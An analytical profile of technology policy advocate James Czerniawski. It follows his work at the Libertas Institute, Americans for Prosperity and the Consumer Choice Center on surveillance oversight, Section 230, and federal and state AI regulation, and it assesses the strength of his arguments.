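# James Czerniawski: career and public work in technology policy

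## Who is James Czerniawski, and how did he enter technology policy?

James Czerniawski is an American technology policy analyst who argues for light regulation of new technology and tight limits on government surveillance. Since 1 July 2025 he has been Head of Emerging Technology Policy at the Consumer Choice Center, a consumer advocacy group in Washington, D.C. When announcing his appointment, the Consumer Choice Center (2025) listed artificial intelligence governance first among his subjects, followed by data privacy, content moderation, antitrust and intellectual property.

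Czerniawski is an advocate who makes a free-market case to American legislators on AI law, and he holds no public office. He was already doing this before he took his present post, when he worked for Americans for Prosperity, a free-market advocacy group. In March 2025, while he worked there, he testified to a Texas House committee on the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, according to the group's *Legislative Comment*. The same month, he and Faith Burns sent the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy advice on carrying out an AI action plan. By then he had also testified to the US House Judiciary Committee on surveillance.

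Much of the argument over AI law in the United States is about whether Congress or the states should write it. Federal preemption means a national law overrides state laws on the same subject. Supporters fear a "patchwork" of differing state laws that one company must obey at once. Opponents answer that people will lose existing protections if Congress overrides state laws and puts little in their place.

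People also disagree about how strict the rules should be, whoever writes them. Permissionless innovation is the view that the law should allow new technology by default and regulate it only once someone has shown harm. A regulatory sandbox is more cautious. It lets firms test a product under supervision while the regulator relaxes some rules for a limited time. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm to others. Free-market analysts tend to distrust it because it can make a company liable for a risk it should have foreseen, even if no specific rule forbade what the company did.

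Czerniawski's work also repeatedly concerns two federal provisions. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally shields online services from liability for what their users post. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, which also captures some Americans' messages.

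### Education and the Mercatus fellowship

Czerniawski earned a bachelor's degree in economics and early American history at the State University of New York's Purchase College. He then earned a master's in economics at George Mason University in Virginia, where he was an MA Fellow of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center at the university. These details come from biographical notes published by his employers and hosts. The notes closely match, though FreedomFest's *James Czerniawski* (2024), written for a libertarian conference, lists "American history" rather than "early American history". None gives the year of either degree.

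The fellowship was a two-year, full-time program for master's students in economics who wanted careers in public policy. Fellows took advanced training in applied economics and worked with Mercatus staff on subjects such as regulation, financial markets, technology and trade. They also learned to write up economic analysis as journal articles, policy papers, congressional testimony and opinion pieces, according to *Adam Michel’s Mercatus Fellowship Story*, the Mercatus Center's promotional profile of a former fellow. Czerniawski's later output was mainly testimony and opinion pieces.

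Mercatus describes the training only as "applied economics", but George Mason is a leading American center for two traditions that are suspicious of central direction. Austrian economics holds that no planner can gather the knowledge needed to run an economy, because it is scattered among millions of people. Public choice theory assumes that politicians and officials respond to their own incentives, just as economists assume shoppers and firms do. Someone who has absorbed both traditions will ask what the regulator behind a proposed rule can know and what the regulator stands to gain. Mercatus scholars also did much to popularize the phrase "permissionless innovation". It is unclear how much of this Czerniawski learned in the classroom, though his later arguments fit it well.

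Czerniawski took a slightly indirect route into technology policy. The CyberBites Podcast, which interviewed him while he was at his next employer, mentions an earlier job as program coordinator at the American Institute for Economic Research in Great Barrington, Massachusetts. According to its mission statement, reproduced in Charity Navigator's *American Institute for Economic Research*, the institute teaches the value of free enterprise, limited government and sound money. The dates of the job are not on record.

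### The Libertas Institute and the Utah privacy proposal

Czerniawski's first known post in technology policy was as technology and innovation policy analyst at the Libertas Institute, a libertarian think tank in Lehi, Utah. His start date is not on record, but he held the post by July 2020. By 27 August 2021, he had moved to Americans for Prosperity.

Libertas was already working to protect people's privacy from the state. After a 2014 news report that Utah police were intercepting people's calls, texts and locations without a warrant, the institute worked with legislators on a bill to require one. It then took on the third-party doctrine, a Supreme Court precedent under which people lose their legitimate expectation of privacy in anything they voluntarily give to someone else, such as an email provider. In 2019 the Utah Legislature voted unanimously to require police to get a warrant for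 such data. This history comes from State Policy Network, an association of like-minded state think tanks, whose *Utah puts Americans, not government, in charge of digital data* gives Libertas most of the credit.

On 14 May 2020 Libertas published a proposal called the Privacy Protection Act. It addressed an agency's decision to buy a surveillance tool, which comes before the warrants that govern what police may look at in a given case. Two scandals had made such decisions a public issue in Utah. A Georgetown University investigation had shown that the state shared its driver's license database with federal agencies, which ran facial recognition on the photographs. The state had also signed a $21 million contract with Banjo, a company whose AI system was meant to search camera feeds and 911 traffic for signs of emergencies. Agencies suspended their Banjo contracts after reports that its founder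 had past ties to the Ku Klux Klan and had taken part in a shooting at a synagogue. Gehrke (2021) pointed out in The Salt Lake Tribune that the founder's history, not privacy concerns, ended the program.

Utah's existing privacy officer served only Cabinet-level agencies, which left out the attorney general's office, the office that had promoted Banjo to the rest of the state. Libertas wanted a new officer in the state auditor's office and a committee of volunteer experts in technology and privacy, with one or two members from law enforcement. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Proposal seeks to create oversight of government surveillance and tech in Utah* (2020), the committee would spend its first year listing technologies that needed reform and reporting them to the Legislature. Approved technologies would be reviewed every two years.

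Czerniawski made the case for the plan in Government Technology's *Utah Think Tank Pushes for New Layer of Surveillance Oversight*. He described DNA databases, facial recognition, biometrics and location data as forms of government surveillance. He granted that much of it served good ends, such as solving cold cases, but said agencies should not pursue those ends "at the expense of people's rights". He called the proposal a "springboard" and expected it to take about two years to become policy. Connor Boyack, the president of Libertas, made most of the public comments in the Utah newspapers, and nothing on record shows who drafted the text, so it is safer to call Czerniawski one of the plan's advocates than its author.

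The plan drew support from outside libertarian circles. Marina Lowe of the American Civil Liberties Union of Utah told the Deseret News that taking an intrusive tool away from an agency is much harder than vetting it beforehand. Attorney General Sean Reyes backed the idea "in concept" but asked for more discussion. Angela Romero, a Democratic state representative, mostly approved but worried that limits on DNA databases would hamper the search for sex offenders, and that a state cutting its budget in the pandemic might not be able to fund the plan. Boyack conceded that the findings of the officer and the committee would not be binding.

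The Legislature moved faster than Czerniawski had predicted. House Majority Leader Francis Gibson introduced a bill in January 2021, and it passed in that year's session. The Utah Legislature's *Privacy Protection Amendments* (2021) created a Personal Privacy Oversight Commission of twelve unpaid members, with five appointed by the governor, five by the state auditor and two by the attorney general. It also provided for two privacy officers, one under the governor for the agencies he controls and one under the auditor for certain other government bodies. The commission writes standards and training materials, reviews how agencies handle personal data, and may recommend legislation, but its listed duties do not include the power to stop a purchase.

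The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which publishes model bills for state legislators to copy, has a stronger version with the same name and a similar structure. Under ALEC's *The Privacy Protection Act*, the committee tells the auditor when a technology falls below minimum standards, and the auditor may then order the agency to give it up. A state agency would have until 1 June of the following year to comply, and a local agency 180 days, unless its legislature or local government voted to keep the technology. Utah's commission has no comparable duty. Libertas Institute's *HB 491* (2024) later described the state's first step as "an initial process" and supported a further bill to raise the standard.

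### Young Voices and the defense of Section 230

In the Utah campaign, Czerniawski wanted oversight of government's use of technology, while in his journalism from the same period he wanted government to regulate less. By July 2020 he was an associate contributor with Young Voices, a nonprofit that helps young, mostly libertarian writers place opinion pieces and get media appearances. There is no record of when he joined. His author note from that time lists The National Interest, The Salt Lake Tribune and The Washington Examiner among the outlets that had published his work.

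The fullest surviving statement of Czerniawski's views from the Libertas years is *A 'Fairness Doctrine' for the Internet Could Backfire on Conservatives*, an article of 13 July 2020 for the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), a libertarian publisher. The title refers to a federal rule, abandoned in 1987, that required broadcasters to air contrasting views on controversial questions. Some Republicans wanted a similar rule for social media, and President Trump had called for action on Section 230 after Twitter put a warning label on his posts. Czerniawski told his fellow critics of big government that their remedy would hurt them.

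He began by noting that users were uploading 300 hours of video to YouTube every minute, and argued that so much content could flow freely only because Section 230 shielded platforms from liability for each item. He then discussed two proposals to change the law. Senator Josh Hawley's would have required companies to spell out their moderation policies and pledge "good faith" to keep the law's protection. Users who doubted a company's good faith could have sued for up to $5,000 plus legal fees. Czerniawski expected many frivolous suits and thought companies would be too tied to their published policies to adapt. The Department of Justice wanted to withdraw protection from platforms that failed to remove criminal content within a reasonable time. He asked what "reasonable" meant and warned that companies in doubt would delete more, leaving conservatives with less room to speak than before.

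This last step is sound for the Justice Department's plan, since a company that risks a lawsuit for leaving a post up, and risks little for taking it down, has a strong incentive to take it down. It fits Hawley's plan less well, because suits over bad-faith moderation would also punish unfair removals, which might lead a company to remove fewer posts or apply its rules more mechanically.

About 60 percent of Republicans believed that social media companies were biased against conservatives, and Czerniawski also said flatly in the article that they were wrong. He cited figures from CrowdTangle, a data firm that Facebook owned, showing that in the previous month the commentator Ben Shapiro's page had drawn 29 percent of all interactions on political pages on Facebook, and Breitbart's 23 percent. This is evidence that conservative pages reached a great many people, but the complaint was that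 moderators treated conservative posts more harshly than comparable liberal ones. Engagement figures can't settle that, because a popular page can still lose posts unfairly. The case against the two bills doesn't need this claim and would have been stronger without it.

### The drone chapter and the 2021 interview

In August 2021 the Cato Institute published Matthew Feeney's *Eyes to the Sky*, a collection on drones, commerce and privacy. Czerniawski wrote the third of its seven chapters, "Reframing drone policy to embrace innovation in America". The title suggests that his chapter belongs to the book's commercial side, while the closing chapters cover police and federal agencies' use of drones. According to the Cato Institute, one of the book's questions is how to make American regulations "more conducive to innovation".

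Drones were a natural test case for permissionless innovation. Free-market critics complained that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had at first required permission for nearly every commercial flight, which they said came close to a ban and was based more on fear than evidence. The agency later wrote general rules for small drones, known as Part 107, and granted waivers for operations beyond those rules. The Libertas Institute argues that the waivers show regulators can safely suspend some rules while an industry develops, and that the same process could be a model for a federal regulatory sandbox. Drones also raised an early form of the preemption question. Federal authority over the air had in practice begun at about 500 feet, but drones fly much lower, so Laura Donohue of Georgetown University asks how far down that authority reaches and what it leaves to the states.

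Czerniawski explained his motives that same month in America's Future's *Member Spotlight* (2021), a friendly profile by a network for young professionals of libertarian and conservative views. He said technology can "both empower and threaten liberty" because it improves people's lives and widens their choices, but also lets federal and state governments watch "otherwise innocent Americans" in the name of public safety. In both the Utah proposal, which adds an oversight body, and the defense of Section 230, which resists oversight, he likewise wants to limit the government's power. He also credited the network with improving his writing and his pitches to editors.

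Asked which book or author had most influenced him, he chose *Doing Bad by Doing Good* (2013) by Christopher Coyne, an economist at George Mason. Czerniawski doesn't say that he studied under him. Coyne argues that humanitarian action by governments often fails because of the limits on what planners can know and the political incentives they face. Czerniawski drew the general lesson that well-intentioned policies sometimes miss their goal and can "make matters worse", so an analyst has to think through a policy's unintended consequences before supporting it. The FEE article of the year before follows the same pattern, with conservatives demanding more speech online and getting less.

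This is a good habit of mind, but it doesn't settle whether a privacy statute or an AI safety rule at home would backfire in the same way. Coyne's cases concern governments intervening in places they understand poorly, so each domestic rule has to be judged separately. Leaving a technology alone has unintended consequences too. Czerniawski's own Utah campaign was based on that point, since Banjo got its contracts while no one was responsible for asking how its system would affect people's privacy.

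## What did he do at Americans for Prosperity?

By August 2021 Czerniawski was working for Americans for Prosperity, a national advocacy group with state chapters that campaigns for lower taxes and lighter regulation. The industrialists Charles and David Koch founded it in 2004, and Data Center Knowledge's *What a GOP Sweep of Congress Would Mean for Tech Policy*, published after the 2024 election, still calls it "Koch-backed". The law does not require such groups to publish their donors' names, so there is no full public list of its funders. Its sister charity, the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, won a Supreme Court case in 2021 against a California rule that made charities tell the state who their largest donors were. The Koch connection is relevant, but Czerniawski held much the same views before the group hired him.

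His title was senior policy analyst for technology and innovation. He wrote comments to federal agencies, testified to legislatures, briefed lawmakers and supplied quotes for press releases. He often wrote with a colleague who knew the relevant law or industry, and he signed on the organization's behalf, so his own positions are hard to separate from the group's. He stayed until mid-2025.

### Technology priorities in 2022

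In an interview that Americans for Prosperity (2022) published that February, Czerniawski set out the group's technology priorities for the year without mentioning AI. He thought the most serious threats were new antitrust bills and changes to Section 230. One antitrust bill would have stopped online platforms worth more than $600 billion from favoring their own products. He also opposed the EARN IT Act, which he said would stifle technology that protects online privacy, and an app store bill, which he said undermined private companies' right to make contracts. He was working on surveillance and facial recognition with a colleague in criminal justice, and teaching lawmakers about regulatory sandboxes and permissionless innovation.

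He summed up his view of the internet as "don't kill the golden goose". He argued that more regulation would bring back the gatekeepers that the internet had removed, while competition would deal with unpopular companies. People who disliked Twitter's moderation had created Parler, and people who disliked YouTube's had Rumble.

Rumble is a fair example, but Parler is a poor one, because in January 2021 Apple and Google removed it from their app stores and Amazon stopped hosting it. Parler's founders could start a rival to Twitter, but they still needed other large companies to distribute and host it. The app store bill that Czerniawski opposed was meant to reduce part of that dependence.

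### Biden's executive order and the Defense Production Act

AI became a main subject of his work in 2023. On 30 October that year, President Biden signed an executive order on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. According to Americans for Prosperity's *News round-up*, the order required companies to give the government the results of their red-team tests, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. It also encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to use its existing powers on AI and was meant to make immigration easier for skilled workers.

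Czerniawski responded the same day, in Americans for Prosperity's *President Biden’s Executive Order on AI Reinforces His Administration’s Hostility Toward Emerging* (2023). He said the order risked "hamstringing AI's promise to improve our lives" and copied Europe's "abysmal" technology policy, though he approved of its immigration measures. He did not say which provision would hold AI back.

He made a fuller case in an essay that Americans for Prosperity (2024) published on 2 May. Biden had based part of the order on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government prioritize its own contracts and redirect supply chains in an emergency. Czerniawski argued that there was no war or emergency, and that a president who regulates a whole industry by decree sidesteps Congress. He also compared the order to officials' pressure on social media companies to remove posts, and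 warned that with AI "your content might never even make it into the conversation". This comparison is strained, because requiring companies to report safety tests does not restrict what their systems may say.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out part of the order. Developers of advanced AI models and owners of large computing clusters would have had to report to the department every quarter, according to the law firm Steptoe. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024) asked the department to withdraw the rule, saying that it would deter innovation and put companies' secrets at risk. On 15 October, Czerniawski discussed the subject on the podcast American Potential with Thomas Kimbrell, an analyst at the foundation. According to the episode's description, their main points were that the administration was using emergency powers on companies that were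 not government contractors, that overregulation would help China, and that Congress should take the lead.

The department argued that it could not protect the country from a technology it knew little about. Officials said the rule would help them "keep pace with new developments", the law firm Paul, Weiss reported. The Defense Production Act also lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defense, a more modest power than the one Czerniawski described. Some people wanted the rule to go further. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with extreme risks from AI, Chaudhry (2024) asked for fuller reports and a confidential channel for workers at AI companies.

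President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day in office in January 2025. Alondra Nelson, who had led Biden's science and technology office, told Fortune (2025) that the policies protected both innovation and the public, and that Trump was preparing to unwind programs "already helping people". The revocation supports Czerniawski's point about Congress, since Biden had acted without it and Trump could undo the order just as easily. Two months later, Czerniawski made the same point to his own side, warning the Trump administration that a future president could easily undo its actions on AI.

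### Labels on political advertisements

In 2024 Czerniawski also worked on AI in elections with Scott Blackburn, who managed the group's legal portfolio. In May they asked a Senate committee to reject three bills on the subject (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Urges Congress to Reject Misguided AI and Elections Legislation*, 2024). In July the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed requiring political and issue advertisements on radio and television to disclose AI-generated content. Americans for Prosperity (2024) announced on 19 September that the two had filed a comment against the plan, though the group's index lists the comment under 1 November.

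Czerniawski and Blackburn's best argument, in the comment that Americans for Prosperity (2024) filed, was that the FCC's draft definition was too broad. It covered any image, audio or video "generated using computational technology" that depicted a person or event. They pointed out that this would include a candidate's photograph with a blemish removed, or an American flag added behind a speaker. If nearly every advertisement carried the label, voters could not use it to identify the deceptive ones. A ten-second advertisement might also have to spend as much time on disclaimers as on its message. The burden would fall hardest on challengers with little money, who had the most to gain from cheap AI tools.

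They also argued that the FCC lacked the legal authority. Congress had put the Federal Election Commission in charge of regulating disclaimers on political advertisements, and that agency had decided that it needed no new rules on AI. Under the Supreme Court's "major questions" doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great political or economic significance must point to clear authorization from Congress, but the FCC was relying on a general rulemaking provision from 1937.

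They wanted regulators to rely on existing law and on the disclosure policies that Google, Meta and Microsoft had adopted, rather than write a new rule. Their main example was a robocall in New Hampshire that used a fake Biden voice to tell people not to vote in the primary. Investigators found the source within three weeks. The man responsible faced a proposed $6 million fine and 26 criminal charges. This shows that the law could punish a fraud, but by then the primary was over, and a label is supposed to reach voters before they decide.

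Public Citizen, a consumer rights group, strongly supported the FCC's plan, saying that misleading AI audio and video was spreading. Czerniawski and Blackburn cited research that found AI interference in only 19 of more than 100 national elections since 2023, with no clear sign that it had changed the results. That is good evidence against the more alarming predictions, though voters may have an interest in knowing that a video is fake even if it does not change an election's result. Their objection to the definition was also a reason to narrow it, but they did not offer a narrower one.

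### Advice on the AI Action Plan

After Trump's return to office, Czerniawski could propose policy to a friendly administration. On 18 February 2025 he appeared again on the *American Potential* podcast. According to the description of the episode, *Protecting Innovation*, he called for light regulation of AI and for privacy law that would prevent a patchwork of state rules. The White House was then collecting public advice on an AI action plan, and on 14 March he and Faith Burns, the group's energy policy fellow, sent theirs.

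The main concern in Americans for Prosperity's *AI Action Plan* (2025) was the number of state AI bills. The plan counted more than 800 since January, or about 11 a day, and warned that if every state regulated a different aspect of AI, the cost of compliance would stifle competition and hold back economic growth. The count somewhat overstates the problem, since most bills never become law. The plan also criticized Colorado's broad AI law, which Governor Jared Polis had signed while warning that it could "tamper innovation", and California's SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced models that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed.

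They asked the White House to promote a moratorium that would create "a learning period on AI for Congress and federal regulators". Taken literally, this would pause federal rules and leave the states free to act. They probably wanted to restrain the states as well, though they never say so outright in the comment. The precedent they gave was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which stopped state and local governments from taxing internet access.

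They also wanted Congress to create a federal sandbox for AI, and they supported Senator Mike Lee's PIONEER Act, which would set up an office of regulatory relief inside the White House's regulatory review office. They defended open-source AI, which anyone can inspect and build on. They argued that the law should target harmful uses after the fact and treat open and closed systems alike. As evidence, they cited an estimate that open source had created more than $8 trillion in value, but that figure is for open-source software in general and is weak evidence about AI models.

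They added that every agency should have its own version of Operation Warp Speed, the program that helped produce COVID-19 vaccines in nine months. They credited its success to private companies and a government that removed obstacles for them. But the government also committed billions of dollars to buy doses before regulators had approved them, so the program fits poorly with the view that the state should do less.

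The White House published its plan in July, after Czerniawski had left. Americans for Prosperity welcomed it in *AFP Applauds White House Directive on AI* and again asked Congress to write the policy into law. There is no evidence of how much his advice influenced the plan.

### The Texas bill

On 26 March 2025 he testified to a Texas House committee on HB 149, the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. Representative Giovanni Capriglione, who chaired the committee, wrote the bill. His earlier version, HB 1709, would have given companies that built or used "high-risk" AI systems a duty of care to prevent discrimination. Governor Glenn Youngkin of Virginia had just vetoed a similar bill.

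HB 149, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, was narrower and mostly banned harmful purposes. As introduced, it prohibited AI systems that deliberately encouraged suicide, violence or crime, and systems meant to discriminate unlawfully against a protected class. State agencies had to tell people when they were dealing with AI and could not use it for social scoring, which means rating people on their behavior and then treating them worse in unrelated settings. Consumers could appeal an AI decision that harmed their health, safety or basic rights. The attorney general would enforce the bill but had to give a company 60 days to fix a violation first. Fines started at $10,000 and reached $200,000 for a violation the company could not fix. The bill also created a sandbox in which companies could test systems for up to 36 months.

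Czerniawski (2025) praised Capriglione for removing "many onerous and problematic provisions" and for focusing on government's use of AI. But he asked the committee to oppose the bill "in its current form" and offered to work with Capriglione on a better one.

He objected mainly to a section on political viewpoints. It banned AI systems that intentionally discriminated against people for their political beliefs, and it barred social media companies from using AI to remove or restrict users' posts because of their political speech. Czerniawski said this treated political viewpoint as a protected class, which expanded discrimination law and infringed companies' right to free speech. He also said it contradicted another section, under which a disparate impact (a worse outcome for one group) did not by itself prove intent to discriminate. This criticism is weak, because the general ban on viewpoint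 discrimination also required intent.

His objection to the social media provision was stronger. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent two cases about state content moderation laws back to the lower courts, but a majority said that platforms exercise protected editorial judgment when they choose which posts to show. Czerniawski warned that Texas would spend taxpayers' money defending a provision that conflicted with that view. NetChoice, the technology trade group that had brought the case, made much the same argument to the committee. Under the provision's own terms, courts should read it consistently with the Constitution and Section 230, but doing so might have left little of it in effect.

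Czerniawski accepted that people had reason to worry about content moderation, but thought legislators should restrain government instead of the platforms. He cited *Murthy v. Missouri*, a case about federal officials pressing social media companies to remove posts. The Supreme Court had dismissed the case because the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue, so it never ruled on whether the pressure was unlawful. He preferred Trump's executive order against federal censorship and said any further measures belonged in a separate bill.

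For AI itself he recommended "right to compute" bills like those in New Hampshire and Montana, which would require any government limit on the use of computing to be narrowly tailored. He also recommended Utah's sandbox and "learning laboratory". Oddly, he did not mention that HB 149 also had a sandbox. He also did not discuss the fines or the right to appeal, which would probably have concerned more businesses than the section on political speech.

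The bill had conservative and business supporters. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, said it gave companies regulatory certainty, a sandbox and protection from expensive lawsuits. A market research trade group also supported the bill in comments collected by the Texas House of Representatives (2025) for the same hearing. The Texas Legislature's *Bill Analysis* records witnesses' fears that unchecked AI could compromise privacy, perpetuate bias or make mistakes that hurt consumers. In his testimony, Czerniawski answered those fears only by quoting Youngkin's view that existing laws already covered discrimination, privacy and libel.

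Governor Greg Abbott signed HB 149 on 22 June 2025. Before passing it, the Texas Legislature replaced the section on political viewpoints and content moderation with a ban on AI systems whose sole purpose is to violate people's constitutional rights. It also removed the right to appeal. The law keeps the fines, the sandbox and the limits on government, and it explicitly bars private citizens from suing under it.

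The law therefore included the change Czerniawski had argued for most, though he had asked the committee not to advance the bill. NetChoice and others had pressed for the same change, and nothing on record shows whose argument persuaded legislators.

### Energy for data centers

His last known AI filing for the group was about electricity. On 15 May 2025 he and Burns wrote to Representative Julie Fedorchak, who was gathering advice for a congressional working group on AI and energy. He had also testified to Congress on surveillance that April.

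Most of the letter describes the growth in demand for electricity, in passages taken almost word for word from their March comment to the White House. Data centers used about 2 percent of American electricity, and Goldman Sachs expected their demand for power to grow by 160 percent by 2030. Georgia's main utility expected its load to grow by about 8,200 megawatts in six years. Czerniawski and Burns noted that states were struggling to decide who should pay for the new power plants and lines, but said only that "practical solutions can be identified" and offered to help find them (Americans for Prosperity, 2025).

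The March comment had been much more specific. In it, they asked the government to expand the energy supply instead of restraining demand, mainly by making permits easier to get. They also suggested leasing federal land for data centers, but admitted that water would be a problem in the West. To show how regulation delays construction, they wrote that the United States had completed only one newly licensed reactor in the nearly fifty years since it set up its nuclear regulator. In fact, two had entered service at the Vogtle plant in Georgia by 2024, seven years behind schedule.

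## What has he argued at the Consumer Choice Center?

Czerniawski took charge of technology policy at the Consumer Choice Center, a much smaller organization. His subjects there include AI, surveillance and digital rights management, the software that controls what buyers can do with video games they have paid for. He focuses on the United States but also works with partners abroad, according to the center's announcement. Some of this work, including testimony he submitted to New Hampshire's Committee on Commerce and Consumer Affairs on 13 January 2026, is about platform regulation and not AI safety.

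The Consumer Choice Center's profile still listed him as Head of Emerging Technology Policy in May 2026. No later record shows whether he holds the post in late 2026.

### The Center and its funding

Students For Liberty, a libertarian student organization, launched the Consumer Choice Center in February 2017, and the Center became independent in 2020. It calls itself a consumer group, but it mainly defends people's freedom to buy things, while older consumer groups mostly ask government to restrain sellers. The Center's *Who We Are* lists past campaigns against sugar taxes and for legal cannabis. The Center also helped found the World Vapers' Alliance, which campaigns against restrictions on e-cigarettes.

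The Consumer Choice Center took in $6.3 million in contributions in 2024 and had three employees, according to its *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. The Center says the money comes from corporations, foundations and individuals, and it rejects government funding "in any form" in *Our Principles*. Like Americans for Prosperity, it is not required to name its donors and does not do so.

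Some backers are known anyway. Tobacco Tactics' *Consumer Choice Center*, a critical profile by University of Bath researchers who monitor the tobacco industry, lists funding from Japan Tobacco International, British American Tobacco, Philip Morris International and Altria. The first two declared their support in the EU's lobbying register as recently as 2025. The EU removed the Center itself from that register in May 2022, after complaints and a check for errors and omissions. New rules required groups like it to declare their larger sources of funding, and the Center had not updated its entry. *US Oil-Linked Pressure Group Attacks EU Green Policies, Breaks Lobbying Rules* (2023) reports that DeSmog asked whether the new rules had led to the removal but got no answer.

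The Center has also said that the digital, cryptocurrency and financial technology industries support it, which matters more for Czerniawski's work. It says funders don't influence its editorial decisions. But it also says it chooses pressing issues and then raises money for larger campaigns on them, so funding probably affects which subjects get the most attention. Nothing on record connects a donor to anything Czerniawski has written, but readers can't check whether companies that would gain from his proposals help pay for his work.

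### The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act

His most detailed argument at the Center is against the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, an outline of which Republican Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee published in December 2025. The proposal combined new duties for AI developers with rules on child safety, copyright and social media. Czerniawski replied on 12 January 2026 in the Center's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Gets AI Policy Wrong*.

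Czerniawski first objected to the duty of care. Under the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, developers would have to prevent and mitigate "foreseeable harm to users", and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would write rules setting minimum safeguards. He argued that "foreseeable harm" is not a technical standard, and that regulators, trial lawyers and activists would read their own priorities into it, so developers could not know in advance what the law required.

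He then argued that this uncertainty would limit what AI systems tell people, because developers that fear a lawsuit or an FTC case will filter heavily and steer their models away from controversial topics. As evidence that the fear is realistic, he said the FTC's leaders had signaled in 2023 that they could already penalize developers over training data and model outputs. He had made a similar argument about Section 230 in 2020, predicting that platforms facing more lawsuits would delete more posts.

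He argued that large companies could bear all this most easily because they have the lawyers and compliance staff that startups and open-source developers lack. A law that politicians aim at Big Tech would therefore protect it from competitors. He applied the same reasoning to two other parts of the outline. One would let people sue developers over defective or unreasonably dangerous AI systems. The other would let them sue companies that train AI on their personal data or copyrighted work without consent.

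His complaint about vagueness would also apply to much of existing law. Courts in negligence cases have long judged whether people took reasonable care to prevent foreseeable harm, and in an article on an Ohio bill he named negligence law among the reasons new AI rules were unnecessary. FTC rules would make the duty more definite, but they would also give the agency more of the power he distrusts. His argument about filtering is stronger, because a developer is more likely to be sued over a harmful answer than over a needless refusal. However, he did not discuss the outline's regular audits of high-risk systems for bias, including political bias, which would partly offset that pressure to filter.

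The argument about large companies is strongest on training data, because if developers need consent for millions of works, those that can pay for them have an advantage. But the outline would let copyright owners license their work collectively and would require equal access for competing AI developers. It would also make the very largest platforms work with rival services and stop them from favoring their own products. Czerniawski mentioned none of these provisions. He also warned that the outline would weaken Section 230 through "vague standards", but its new exception to immunity would cover only platforms that purposefully facilitate or solicit content that violates federal criminal law.

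He offered four alternatives:

- a clear federal standard for developing and deploying AI models, which would preempt state law
- narrow rules against actual harms
- regulatory sandboxes and safe harbors, which protect companies from liability if they meet set conditions
- a general preference for permissionless innovation

He did not say what the federal standard would require, although much of the disagreement is about that. Blackburn's outline would already have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, and most state laws on unauthorized digital replicas of performers. It would have left general laws in place, including the common law under which people sue for negligence.

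Blackburn released a fuller discussion draft in March 2026, two months after Czerniawski's article, and defended it in April. In *America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence*, Blackburn (2026) argued that technology companies should owe their customers a duty of care, as makers of coffee pots and operators of aircraft already do. She said chatbots had sexualized children and encouraged users to kill themselves. Her draft would ban companies from offering companion chatbots to minors. By her description, it kept the duty of care and the right to sue over training data, so Czerniawski's objections to both probably still apply.

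Blackburn's comparison is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, because other industries operate under a similar duty, but it does not address filtering. A safer coffee pot is still about as useful to its owner, while a chatbot that avoids every risky subject is less useful. Blackburn also did not address the burden on small companies, beyond promising "regulatory certainty". She welcomed recent verdicts on social media in California and New Mexico, which are some evidence for Czerniawski's view that existing law can reach these harms. But a verdict comes after a child has suffered, and she wanted companies to prevent the harm.

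### The case for a federal standard

Blackburn and Czerniawski both want national rules for AI. In December 2025 President Trump tried to move toward them without Congress by issuing an executive order that told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also lets the Commerce Department withhold broadband grants from states with "onerous" AI rules, according to The Regulatory Review's *President Trump Targets State AI Regulations* (2026).

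In the Consumer Choice Center's *American AI Leadership Requires a National Framework*, Czerniawski welcomed the order but called it "a bridge", saying that only Congress could create a stable, long-term framework. This matches what he had said about Biden's and Trump's earlier actions on AI. He was less consistent about the Federal Communications Commission. The order told the commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules. In 2024 he had argued that the commission lacked the authority to require labels on AI-generated political advertisements, but he raised no such doubt about the order.

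The Consumer Federation of America, another consumer group, attacked the order in its *CFA Statement on Trump's Executive Order on State AI Regulation* (2025). Ben Winters, the group's director of AI and data privacy, called stopping state regulation "unpopular, undemocratic, and dangerous" and pointed out that such efforts had repeatedly failed in Congress. Czerniawski worries that some products will never reach consumers, while Winters worries that consumers will lose the protections states provide.

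In 2026 the White House published an AI policy framework for Congress to turn into law. In the Consumer Choice Center's *Consumers Win With White House's National AI Policy Framework*, Czerniawski said it "strikes the right balance" between states' rights, child protection, free speech and other aims. Blackburn says her draft would accomplish the framework's six objectives. If both can endorse the framework, it must leave much of their dispute open.

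He bases his case against state AI rules partly on the number of bills. State legislators introduced more than 1,100 in 2025, and nearly a quarter came from California, Colorado, Illinois and New York. But nearly a quarter of Americans live in those four states, so their share is unremarkable, and most of the bills came from other states. His better argument is that a rule in one large state affects consumers everywhere, because companies often find it easier to change a product for the whole country than to make a separate version for California.

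### Colorado and Ohio

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024, and in August 2025 its legislature considered replacing it during a special session on the budget. Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez proposed the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Sunshine Act. Czerniawski called the effort "rushed and even more detrimental" in the Consumer Choice Center's *Colorado Risks Another Misstep on AI Rules* (2025). The Center said the bill's broad language might restrict ordinary spreadsheet and design software, and that courts would end up deciding what counted as reasonable protection. It asked legislators to wait for the next session, set up a working group, clarify that existing laws apply to AI, and consider Utah's sandbox.

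The statement calls the proposal "Senate Bill 25B-0017", which is probably a drafting number, since the legislature numbered Rodriguez's bill SB 25B-004. Legislators reduced the bill to a delay of the 2024 law until the end of June 2026, which was close to the Center's first request.

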